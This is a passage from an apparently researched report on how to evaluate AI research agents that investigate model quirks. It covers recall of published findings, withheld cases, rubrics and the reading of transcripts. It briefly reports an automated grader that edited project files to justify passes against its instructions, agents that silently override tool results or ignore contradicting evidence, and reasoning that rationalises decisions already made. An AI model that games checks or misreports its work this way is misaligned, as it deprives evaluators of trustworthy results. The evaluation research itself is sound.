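Evidence from other fields seems to conflict. Scores fell after the cutoff in Cui's neuroscience tasks and in Huang and colleagues' tests on software bugs. Neither Kim and colleagues' literature searches nor *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of new research ideas, clearly showed that exposure helped. But the tasks differ, and remembering a published paper would help much more with some than with others.

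In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, Live-kBench, agents fix crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent gets the source code, a crash report and a program that triggers the crash. It writes a patch and can test it. The benchmark measures whether the patch stops the crash and whether a language model judges it to have the same structure and logic as the kernel developers' patch.

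Huang and colleagues ran an agent on Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of 534 bugs, then compared bugs that developers had fixed by the end of January 2025 with those fixed later. At least one of the ten patches matched the developers' patch for 33.0% of the earlier bugs and 26.3% of the later ones. They describe this as a 25% advantage, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is 6.8 percentage points. The published percentages imply that there were 218 earlier bugs and 316 later ones. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance could explain the gap.

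The pattern across attempts is more suggestive of recall. As the number of attempts rose from one to ten, the gap in matching patches grew from 2.6 to 6.8 points, while the gap in stopped crashes shrank from 6.3 to 3.3. Remembering the developers' patch would mainly help an agent reproduce it, whereas many different patches can stop a crash. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced more matching patches for earlier bugs, 13.3% compared with 11.3%, but this isn't independent confirmation because it used the same bugs and dividing date. Huang and colleagues checked that the groups had similar patch sizes and covered many of the same parts of the kernel, but the later bugs could still have been harder in other ways.

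In InquiTree, an agent works through a published neuroscience study without running any experiments. It proposes a topic to explore and then an experiment, and a program checks whether each proposal is close enough in meaning to what the paper's researchers did. If not, the agent gets a hint, and after four failures it is told the intended step. It then reads a description of the paper's result. At the end, a language model compares the agent's conclusions with the paper's, and a conclusion earns full marks only if the agent has seen the results that support it. An agent that remembers the paper can therefore benefit both by proposing the expected steps and by knowing the conclusion.

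Cui tested models from several developers on 30 papers. All except DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on papers published after their knowledge cutoffs. Cui does not report matching the papers on difficulty and shows the scores only in a graph, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. He interprets the drop as a sign that models rely heavily on familiar knowledge, but says that testing this will require stricter controls.

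The answers in ScholarCatalyst are different because most came from the researchers' own accounts rather than their papers. Kim and colleagues asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. An agent gets a research question as it stood at the start of the project and has to find those papers among about 191,000. For the narrower questions, the finished paper didn't cite 43.6% of the right answers. Reading the finished paper helps surprisingly little, since Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 32.2% of the right papers for the main research questions when it had the full text and bibliography.

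Claude Fable 5.1, which may have been trained on the finished papers, placed 51% of the right papers in its top 20 for those main questions. GPT-4.1, which could not have been trained on them, placed 37% with the same kind of agent. Fable is also a much stronger model, so the comparison can't show whether the gap comes from exposure or ability. In another test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was given the finished paper's title and abstract. It found 31% of the right papers from memory and 50% when it could also search. Kim and colleagues conclude that the title and abstract helped mainly by guiding the search.

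In AgentIdeaBench, Mo and colleagues ask models to propose a new hypothesis in a narrow field of research, so there is no published answer to recall. Three other models rate each proposal for originality, feasibility and other qualities. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores rose by 0.54 points for each year later a model's cutoff was when the models received a reading list, and by 1.16 when they searched the literature themselves. Mo and colleagues attribute this to general ability rather than memory of particular papers. Models given a reading list did not score significantly higher than models given only the name of the field, which suggests that they already knew enough to write a plausible proposal. Such background knowledge helps a model make informed guesses, but a high rating is not evidence that it recalled a published finding.

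These differences could explain the disagreement even if all the models remembered the same amount. The drops appeared where a published answer existed and the score rewarded matching it, and both conditions hold in a test on natural quirks. There, exposure is likely to help most when grading requires specific details, such as the exact trigger, because an agent could find a general description in many other ways.

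### Two agents with different cutoffs

With a single agent, the evaluator has to trust the difficulty ratings. A second agent with an earlier cutoff gives a more direct measure of difficulty. The evaluator chooses two groups of quirks:

- Earlier quirks, which people first described after the older agent's release but before the newer agent's cutoff.
- Later quirks, which people first described after the release of both agents.

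The older agent can't recall any of them, so if it does better on one group, that group is probably easier. The newer agent can recall only the earlier quirks. In this invented example, both agents investigate the same cases:

| | Earlier quirks | Later quirks | Earlier minus later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Newer agent | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The older agent's results suggest that the earlier quirks are slightly easier, by about 5 points. Subtracting this from the newer agent's gap leaves the part that difficulty doesn't explain:

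(70 − 50) − (40 − 35) = 15 points

These 15 points are consistent with recall. The newer agent's 15-point lead on the later quirks shows that it is also better in general, but that lead cancels out if it is the same in both groups. The newer agent's 50% on the later quirks is a better guide than its 70% to how it would do on an undocumented model.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- *The dates are right.* If the older agent has read about some of the earlier quirks, its gap includes recall too, and the subtraction removes too much.
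- *The test conditions are the same.* Both agents need the same tools, budget, instructions and grader, with no web access. Using two models from one developer in the same agent framework makes this easier.
- *Without recall, both agents' scores would change equally between the groups.* This is the hardest assumption to check. A newer agent might be especially good at long conversations, for example, and the earlier group might contain more quirks that need them.
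- *Neither agent is near 0% or 100%.* An agent that already finds almost everything has no room to show an advantage on the easier group.

AgentIdeaBench gives a reason to doubt the third assumption. Literature search raised the scores of the strongest quarter of models by 0.76 points on average but lowered those of the weakest quarter by 0.18. A difference in the type of quirk might also affect strong and weak models in opposite ways.

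Ceilings can even produce a misleading negative result. Suppose the older agent scores 40% on earlier quirks and 20% on later ones, while the newer agent scores 95% and 85%. Subtracting the older agent's 20-point gap from the newer agent's 10-point gap gives −10 points, which would suggest that exposure made the newer agent worse. But the older agent's odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about 2.7 times as high on the earlier quirks, and the same ratio would take the newer agent from 85% to about 94%, close to the 95% it scored. When the result depends this much on whether scores are compared in percentage points or odds, the evaluator should replace the easiest cases before drawing any conclusion about recall.

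Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate includes some informed guessing, since the newer agent may have read about similar quirks in other models or new methods for finding them. The closed-book probe can help because the extra successes should come mostly from quirks that the newer agent can describe without running experiments.

The method also needs many cases. With 100 quirks in each group and one run per quirk, the hypothetical 15-point figure would have a margin of error of about 19 points if all the results were independent. If the agents tend to succeed on the same quirks, comparing their results quirk by quirk reduces that margin.

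FIRE-Bench already has the data for such a comparison, since Wang and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5 in the same framework on the same tasks. Their counts imply that nine tasks fall between the two cutoffs and twelve come after both. The difference between the two agents' scores has a standard deviation of about 18 points across tasks, so the comparison would have a margin of error of about 16 points. With about 25 tasks in each group and a similar spread, the margin would fall to 10 points. The cutoffs are also only four months apart, which leaves little room for a gap around each.

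## Using findings that have not been published

A quirk first described after one agent's cutoff may be in the next agent's training data. Evaluators can avoid this by testing agents before anyone publishes the finding. The quirk is then a *withheld case*, a natural case whose finding is not yet public when agents are tested. Until the finding becomes public, even newer agents can't recall or retrieve it. Agents can still make informed guesses, so a withheld case needs a closed-book probe and a control target like any other case.

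Nobody seems to have published a test of agents on withheld natural quirks. The closest examples come from machine-learning research, mathematics and the social sciences.

### Where to find withheld cases

- *A newly released model.* The evaluator studies an open-weight model in the days after its release, for example by comparing its responses with those of its predecessor. An agent whose training ended before the release can't have read anything about the target. But many other people examine new models too, so the finding may not stay private for long.
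- *Research awaiting publication.* Researchers often have a finished result months before it appears. They have already checked it, and the test may not delay publication at all. They will usually want the evaluator to keep the task and the transcripts private until their paper is out.
- *A developer's internal findings.* Developers audit models before release and may know of quirks they haven't described publicly. The developer chooses which quirks to share, however, and its own agents may have trained on internal documents. These cases are safer for testing other companies' agents.

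Unpublished findings are in limited supply. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten mathematical questions that the researchers had answered but not published. The researchers estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable questions a year, and the project turned to 17 contributors for its next ten problems. An evaluator who wants dozens of withheld quirks will probably need many contributors too.

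### The order of work

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the next round of the project in enough detail to serve as a model. Adapted to quirks, the steps are:

1. *Confirm the quirk with a second team.* The second team gets the target model and a description of the quirk, and writes its own prompts to bring it out. In the mathematics project, an independent expert checked each contributor's solution.
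2. *Check that the finding is new.* Search for earlier reports, including reports about related models, and run the closed-book probe. Abouzaid and colleagues dropped two candidate problems at this stage, one because a model reduced it immediately to a published result and the other because a model's search turned up a paper from which the answer followed quickly.
3. *Freeze the rubric and record its hash.* The rubric lists what a report must contain to earn each mark. The evaluator should also write down how the team found the quirk and how long it took. Contributors to the mathematics project made a similar statement about difficulty before the tests.
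4. *Test the agents.* Run all of them within a short period, and repeat the search for earlier reports just before starting.
5. *Publish.* Release the finding, the rubric and the transcripts together.

A *hash* is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash alone. The evaluator publicly posts the rubric's hash before the test and the rubric itself afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the evaluator didn't change the rubric after seeing the agents' reports.

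A short rubric is easy to guess, and someone could confirm a guess by computing its hash, so the evaluator should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. The evaluator should also reveal the rubric behind every hash, because otherwise they could post several versions and later show only the most convenient one. Abouzaid and colleagues did something similar in the first round of the mathematics project, when they posted encrypted answers and released the readable versions about a week after the questions.

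If the evaluator drops every quirk that a pilot agent finds, the remaining cases will be unusually hard for agents like the pilot. The closed-book probe is a better screen than a pilot run because it removes cases that an agent can answer without investigating.

### Two unpublished papers and a week of agent time

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest precedent in AI research. The study used two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. Four of the papers' authors also co-wrote the study. Each paper's authors wrote its main research question for an agent and later graded the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

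One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an agent framework that works with models from different developers. Each had six days, $3,000 in API credits, additional GPU credits, a virtual machine and open web access, and had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference.

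The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the one on prediction models scored 1. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent framework, had many of the same problems when it was given the second task.

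Withholding the papers ensured that the agents could not remember the findings or look them up, even with full web access. The researchers on both papers noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. If the papers had been published, the agents might have been recalling them. Because they had not, the agents must have formed these hypotheses from general knowledge, the earlier literature or the wording of the task.

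The wording may have contributed a good deal. Kirgis and colleagues say that the authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. But the background supplied with the second question lists four special properties of these prediction models, including that they take in labelled examples directly and that gradients are available while they run. According to the background, a detector that ignores these properties wastes useful information. The agent then tested signals based on attention to the labelled examples and on gradients. The reviewer, who had worked on the same problem, wrote that such signals don't work. An evaluator who writes the task for a withheld quirk also knows the answer, and can unintentionally give away part of it or point to a dead end. Someone who doesn't know the finding should first read the task and try to guess the finding.

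Two cases are too few to show how often agents succeed. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 84%. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, counting two early pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, but these covered the same two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

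The study also can't show how much recall would have helped, because it had no matching questions from published papers. Both agents failed, so there was no success that recall could explain. The study assessed whether each paper was good research, whereas a test on quirks measures whether the agent found one particular fact. An agent might be good at finding such facts and still be unable to write a publishable paper.

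A test can withhold its answers and still be solvable. In the second round of the mathematics project, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

### Blocking access to published answers

Most evaluators will have more published findings than withheld ones. When they use published findings, they can at least prevent the agent from accessing the answer during the test. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) did this when testing whether agents could obtain a paper's results from its data and a description of its methods. It used 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced.

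A language model first read each paper and wrote out the methods, with instructions to leave out all results and conclusions. Another step copied the paper's tables and blanked every number. The agent received the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper or the original code, because in early versions agents that could see the results often copied them.

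Kohler and colleagues also checked whether the isolation held. The paper and the original code were on the same machine as the agent, outside its permitted folder, and the agent's settings restricted web access as far as each framework allowed. After each run, a program searched the logs for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model looked for other breaches. The language model flagged too many runs, so people inspected the serious cases and repeated any run with a confirmed breach. Keeping the rubric for a withheld quirk on a different machine is safer.

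None of this removes what an agent learned in training, which may include the papers themselves. Kohler and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they looked for results that the agent had typed into its code instead of computing. The 299 runs without such results had a higher average grade than the 37 with them, so typing in numbers doesn't seem to have raised scores. Second, they compared five papers published before the models' August 2025 cutoff with five published after it and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that the comparison doesn't rule out exposure during later training.

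The search for typed-in numbers would also miss an agent that kept changing its code until the output came close to an estimate it remembered. The logs of files and web pages wouldn't show this either.

Testing agents on unpublished findings also does not rule out informed guesses. The best agent got the sign (positive or negative) right for 91% of the estimates it produced, but guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%.

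For published cases, the simplest way to deal with web access is to turn it off. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents had to reproduce 72 published estimates with varying amounts of information, from the research question alone to the full set of materials. The experimenters disabled web search and outside files in every condition except the full-materials one, and allowed only the commands that the analysis needed. Comparing the conditions shows how much each added piece of information helps.

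For withheld cases, the evaluator can give the agent web access, as Kirgis and colleagues did, because real auditors would use the web. The evaluator should still log every search the agent makes and every page it opens, since it may find a write-up of something similar. Web access also lets the agent send information out.

### How a withheld finding gets out

*Prompts sent to a provider.* Before the first round of the mathematics project, Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, or longer in some circumstances. For the second round, contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only under terms that required the provider to keep no data. This ruled out early trials on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which wasn't available on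 those terms.

Such terms reduce the risk before the test, but the test also sends the case to a provider. An agent that finds the quirk writes it into its transcript, which passes through the developer's servers if the agent runs on a closed model. If the target is also closed, its developer receives the prompts that bring out the quirk. An evaluator can avoid this second leak by running an open-weight target on their own machines.

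An agent can leak withheld findings through its own actions. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an email account and told them to send drafts to three outside reviewing services. One agent also committed an access token, a kind of password, to its code repository, and anyone could have used it if the repository had been public. Agents working on withheld cases should have only private repositories, and the evaluator should read everything before releasing it.

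*Publications about the test.* The paper on detecting drops in accuracy was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues released their study, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs. But they published the research question and the full review, in which the reviewer says which signals don't work. A later agent could learn from the review what not to try, which makes the question less useful as a test even though the original paper isn't public.

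*Findings about related models.* One problem in the second round of the mathematics project was similar to one its author had already solved in a published paper. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and some copied the earlier paper's terms and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues had run early trials partly to remove problems that could be solved from a closely related proof, but the trials missed this one. Similarly, a research agent could find an unpublished quirk in a new Gemma model by recalling that someone had documented it in an older one.

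Other people may find the same quirk and publish it first. If each quirk had a 5% chance of this every month (an invented figure), about 54% would still be unpublished after a year. The rate is probably higher for a popular model in the weeks after its release.

### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a long, unique piece of text added to a document so that developers can find the document and filter it out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models from 2022, helped to popularise the practice by including one. Even so, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. That is one developer's account of an old model, so it is weak evidence about how carefully developers filter their data in 2026.

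An evaluator can test a model by giving it the first part of a canary string and asking for the rest. If the model completes a long random string correctly, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained the string. That text may have been a discussion of the canary rather than the document the canary was meant to protect. If the model fails, it may still have seen the string, but too rarely to memorise it.

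A canary string protects only the text that contains it. A journalist or forum user who describes a quirk in their own words won't copy the string, so developers who filter for it will still collect the description. Canaries are therefore more useful for rubrics, transcripts and code, which people usually share as whole files. For a withheld case, the string is a backup if someone accidentally makes a private file public.

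### What withholding costs

A withheld finding has had less scrutiny than a published one. If the team has misunderstood the quirk, an agent that describes it correctly will lose marks, as could happen with the mislabelled heads in the box-tracking circuit. Having a second team check the finding reduces this risk but can't replace the many readers of a public paper.

Publishing a finding lets others check it, but also makes it an unreliable test of later agents. Google DeepMind's findings about pairs of Gemini models were new when its agents made them, but any agent trained after the team posted them could recall that Gemini 3 Flash tends to use the name "Elias Thorne". The evaluator then needs a new case, and has to confirm it and write it up.

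Delay can also harm people who use the target model. If a model falsely claims to have run code, users would want to know now, and developers could start fixing it. The test needn't take long if the preparation is done beforehand. Abouzaid and colleagues spent from March 2026 collecting and checking problems, began testing on 28 May, and published the problems and results on 10 June. An evaluator can similarly have the agents and graders ready before the finding is final.

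If a quirk could cause harm, the evaluator should tell the target's developer immediately and set a publication date that doesn't move if the tests run late. The developer may then change a hosted model, which is another reason to use a downloaded copy. If the developer also makes one of the agents, the report could reach that agent's training data, and the evaluator can't check whether it has. It is safest to test that agent before sending the report, provided this takes days rather than months. The evaluator can withhold a quirk indefinitely only if it is harmless, such as a favourite name for characters in stories.

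### Private sets and rolling sets

An evaluator with several withheld cases can keep them private permanently or publish each batch after use and replace it. Mathematics has both kinds of set. FrontierMath has several hundred problems, and all but 12 were private when Abouzaid and colleagues described it in early 2026. IMProofBench, a collection of research-level proof problems, is also private. The First Proof project publishes each batch and planned a third for August to October 2026. In AI research, Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with new unpublished papers.

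A private set lets the evaluator give every new agent the same cases, so the scores are comparable. But each test creates another chance for a leak, and outsiders have to trust the evaluator about who has seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a subset of its problems and solutions. Errors in a private answer key can also last longer because fewer people can check it.

With a rolling set, anyone can inspect the cases after each round, and a leak affects only one batch, but rounds are harder to compare. If an agent succeeds on about half the cases, a batch of ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and the difference between two batches has a margin of about 44. The batches may also differ in difficulty. In the mathematics project, the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight between the first two rounds.

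The evaluator can measure changes in difficulty by running one fixed agent on every new batch, like the older agent in the comparison of two cutoffs. The best choice is an agent built on a downloaded open-weight model. If the agent's score falls from 50% to 30%, the new batch is probably harder, although with ten cases per batch the drop could easily be chance. The evaluator can also keep a few harmless quirks private and give them to every agent alongside the new batch. If a new agent does much better than earlier ones on the private quirks but not on the new batch, the evaluator should check whether the private quirks have leaked.

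## Scoring the investigation and reporting results across cases

Withheld cases are scarce, so most test suites will also include quirks that the agent has probably read about. These quirks can still test the agent if the evaluator gives marks for measurements that the write-ups don't include.

### Asking for more than the published finding

A question can go beyond the literature in several ways:

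- *The exact trigger.* Does Gemma's distress also build up if the user is polite about rejecting its answers, or rejects only every second one?
- *The rate on new prompts.* The evaluator writes fresh prompts and asks how often the quirk appears on them.
- *Other versions.* The agent finds out whether a later release of the target still has the quirk.
- *Held-out predictions.* The agent predicts how the target will respond to inputs that it hasn't been able to try.

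The evaluator has to measure the answers beforehand and keep them private. Telling every agent the published finding at the start also helps, because agents that already remember it will have little advantage over those that don't.

Glitch tokens show how this could work. Land and Bartolo prompted models to repeat a token, and confirmed it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They tested only the 2% or so of each vocabulary that looked most suspicious from the model's weights. Four of their models use the GPT-2 tokenizer, but of the 999 tokens tested in each, they confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 67 in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. An agent that remembers a published list therefore has good candidates for another model with this tokenizer, but doesn't know which tokens are under-trained in that model.

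Suppose a developer releases a new open-weight model that reuses the tokenizer. The evaluator runs the repeat test on all 50,257 tokens in private. The agent can only chat with the model, and has a budget of 5,000 prompts with one token each. The evaluator's proxy also blocks 40 tokens, 20 of which the model can't repeat, without telling the agent about this split. When the budget runs out, the agent answers four questions:

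| Question | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens can't the model repeat? | 3 | A list that closely matches the evaluator's full run |
| How many are there in the whole vocabulary? | 2 | An estimate within 20% of the true count |
| What does the failure depend on? | 2 | A tested account of the leading space, capital letters and the wording of the request |
| Which of the 40 blocked tokens will fail? | 3 | One mark for 26 correct predictions, two for 30, three for 34 |

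An agent gets no credit for naming " SolidGoldMagikarp" or explaining where glitch tokens come from alone. An agent that guessed at random would get 26 or more of the 40 predictions right about 4% of the time. An agent can do better than chance because the failures follow patterns. For example, tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and Land and Bartolo found that the leftover pieces are often under-trained too. But an agent may already know these patterns, so it should also answer the four questions closed-book, and the evaluator should report both scores.

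If nobody releases a suitable model, the evaluator could train GPT-2 XL further on ordinary text. This would probably change which tokens fail, but the case would no longer be entirely natural.

### When the published account is wrong

Errors in a published account can reveal recall, so quirks with a wrong or incomplete write-up make useful cases.

Rumbelow and Watkins counted GPT-2 among the affected models. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. An agent that lists this token for GPT-2 XL without testing it is probably repeating the famous example. The evaluator should still test the token first, because the two teams used different prompts and Land and Bartolo's screening can miss tokens. In OLMo, they confirmed 175 tokens among the 2% that the screening flagged as suspicious, and 191 when they tested the whole vocabulary.

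Comments under Rumbelow and Watkins's post show other gaps. One reader could reproduce the wrong substitutions but not the insults or ominous replies. Another sent tokens one at a time to text-curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model, and found that it also failed to repeat "herical", which wasn't in the original cluster.

Evaluators tend to discard cases where the data don't support the published answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a study of biology agents, found 22 benchmark questions that the supplied data could settle, and dropped four because the data didn't support the official answer. That was sensible for the study's purpose, but those four would have been good tests of recall. An agent that gives the official answer anyway may be relying on prior knowledge, or may have made the same analytical choice as the original researchers. For quirks, the evaluator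 can correct the answer key and record how often agents repeat the published error, such as the mislabelled heads in the box-tracking circuit.

### Reading the transcript

A correct report says little about how the agent reached it, so the grader should also read the transcript, with three questions in mind:

1. *When does the hypothesis first appear?* The grader marks the step where the agent first mentions the quirk and lists what the target had produced by then. If distress is already in the agent's plan before it has sent Gemma a message, the idea came from memory or a guess.
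2. *Could any experiment have refuted it?* For each experiment, the grader writes down which result would have counted against the hypothesis, preferably before looking at the actual result. Ten conversations in which the user rejects every answer can show that Gemma becomes distressed. To show that rejection is the cause, the agent also needs conversations in which the user accepts the answers.
3. *Does each claim rest on logged output?* The grader links every claim in the report to the responses that support it and recalculates the numbers.

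Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues used a more formal scheme in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). They labelled each step of an agent's work as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked steps that depend on one another. Agents made untested claims, meaning hypotheses with no link to a test, in 53% of transcripts and ignored evidence in 68%. They changed their minds in response to a contradicting result in only 26%.

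These figures come from chemistry, physics and similar tasks with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all older models. Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, so it graded some of its own work. Newer agents have similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, reports that agents accept results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence and check their own work too leniently. An untested claim, like an inflated conclusion, is a reason to lower the mark for the investigation, but it is weak evidence that the agent recalled a published finding.

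An evaluator can make transcripts easier to grade by having the agent keep a structured log. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which the agent states how strongly it believes each hypothesis when it proposes it, and must tie every later change of belief to specific evidence. An ordinary planning agent never recorded such changes unprompted. The starting belief helps evaluators spot recall, because an agent that gives a strange and specific quirk a 90% chance before running any experiment has probably read about it. However, the agent chooses the number itself, so it could report 30% even if it remembers the finding.

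### MechEvalAgent

Reading transcripts and rerunning code takes a long time. Bai and colleagues had human experts check the 30 projects in their study, which took an average of 2.2 hours each. They also built MechEvalAgent, a system based on Claude Code that does the same job using the project's plan, code, data and report. It fills in pass-or-fail checklists on three subjects:

- *Coherence:* whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, and the agent justified its choices.
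- *Reproducibility:* whether the code runs, and whether a model in a fresh session can get the same results from the plan and code without seeing the report.
- *Generalizability:* whether the finding holds for at least one new model and one new input.

Hiding the report stops the replicating model from copying its conclusions. A separate agent then checks the replication for information that the project's files don't support, which may mean the model recalled it.

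MechEvalAgent agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of checklist judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 issues that they missed. In one project, the research agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the full dataset gave 0.72. In one of the 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed, the research agent reported a figure from a single translation task as an average over all the tasks.

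Agreement with the experts dropped sharply, to about 45% on average, without either access to code or the ability to run it. Similarly, the classifier in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) was much better at detecting data leakage and selective reporting when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. Evaluators should therefore collect every prompt sent to the target and every reply, as well as the agent's report.

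The 51 additional issues should be treated with some caution. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was checked by only one of them. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which tends to raise the number of issues. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 137 additional issues, so the total also depends on how the issues were counted. The experts examined the output of one run and rated it above 4.7 out of 5. With a majority vote over the three runs instead, agreement rose to 89.4%.

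MechEvalAgent also tended to be lenient. In early versions it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. An evaluator should give an automated grader read-only copies of these files.

The checklist doesn't cover when the hypothesis first appeared or whether an experiment could have refuted it. So an agent that remembers a true finding and confirms it with clean, working code could pass every item.

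### Automatic labels for agent behaviour

Some evaluators use simple programs to label transcripts, for example to count how often an agent checked its results. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka audited such programs in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026). They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator, without telling the models that it returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They could then compare the labels with what had happened.

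The label for verification was the least reliable. The program counted a check whenever an agent repeated an earlier calculation. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 transcripts (83%), but most transcripts contained no checking, so labeling every transcript "no" would also have scored well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the program counted a check that the reviewer did not, often because the agent was stuck in a loop.

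Human graders find this hard too. Two people who labelled 40 random transcripts without seeing the automatic labels agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.29. "Did the agent verify its finding?" is therefore too vague for a rubric. A better question is whether the agent tested the quirk on at least five new prompts after first stating it, because graders can count those prompts.

Adeniji and colleagues also found many silent overrides, where a model replaces a wrong tool result without saying so. In one transcript, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6. Opus 4.8 did this in 57% of the cases where the program could identify which value the model had used. The answers were often right, but they came from the model's own knowledge instead of the tool. A research agent could similarly keep a published finding when a target model's replies contradict it,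 without mentioning the contradiction.

Agents behaved differently when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. In a chemistry task that required looking up molecular energies, five models used a wrong value in 681 of 702 decidable cases. An agent that carefully checks a familiar quirk may therefore check an unfamiliar one much less.

For each automatic label, Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting the evidence for it, any human corrections, whether the question applied to that transcript, and whether a time limit or server error cut the run short. Cut-off runs can lower a model's score substantially. The model nemotron-3-ultra, for example, was correct in 83.1% of all its runs but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer.

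### Answers that the agent doesn't write down

Even a perfect reading of the transcript may not reveal when an agent arrived at an answer, because the agent may hold it long before mentioning it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed this for multiple-choice questions by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could identify the answer well before another model could tell it from the written reasoning. On harder science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept pace with its internal answer, but GPT-OSS-120B's still lagged noticeably. If this carries over to research agents, transcripts may be least informative when the agent is recalling.

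A model's written reasoning can also justify a choice it has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) that they could predict whether a model would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the decision by altering the model's activations, the reasoning often defended the new decision. An agent could similarly remember a quirk, run sensible experiments and write a transcript that leads to the conclusion it already had.

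Evaluators can copy the session after each experiment and ask each copy to submit its final report immediately. This doesn't require reading the model's activations, which evaluators can't do for most closed models. If a copy names the quirk before the target has shown any sign of it, the agent had the answer, or a good guess, earlier than it appears from the transcript. Boppana and colleagues used a similar method on multiple-choice questions. Asking for early reports may also reveal memories that a closed-book probe misses because they surface only after a cue from the target.

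Zhang and Li prove that no method of grading a single run can show whether an agent recalled its answer or derived it from the data. For any transcript and answer, two agents could produce exactly the same text from the same data but respond differently from each other if the data changed. The evaluator therefore has to change the data to tell them apart.

Zhang and Li did this for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They prepared versions of each dataset with the evidence left intact, removed or reversed, and ran the same agents on every version. Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, averaged 95% accuracy on the original data and 83% with no data at all. Zhang and Li then counted an answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By this standard the average fell to 41%. When they deleted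 the gene PECAM1 from one dataset, an agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer.

On the ten questions about particular genes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93% when codes replaced them. The agents could analyse the evidence, but prior knowledge seems to have competed with it. Language models given the original answer key for judging usually preferred runs that ignored the reversed data. They did much better when told to grade the use of evidence instead of agreement with the key.

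For a quirk, the evidence is intact in the untouched target and missing in a control target. To reverse the evidence, the evaluator could train a copy of Gemma to become distressed when users praise it instead of when they reject its answers. That copy is partly a model organism, so the evaluator must check that the training worked. An agent that remembers the published quirk can still pass by reporting what each target actually does.

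### Whether recall should count against an agent

Human researchers are expected to know the literature. An auditor who examined Gemma-3-27B without knowing about its distress would waste time and might miss it. Remembering a published quirk also gives an agent a hypothesis to test, as in much of science. It can even be reasonable to trust prior knowledge over the data. Zhang and Li concede that a scientist might distrust data that contradict well-established biology, though most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Their measure doesn't penalise prior knowledge as long as the agent responds to the evidence.

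The case against counting recall is that recall doesn't help with a model that nobody has documented, and can do harm if the agent attributes an older model's quirks to it. Counting recall also makes agents hard to compare, because a later training cutoff can raise an agent's score without any improvement in skill.

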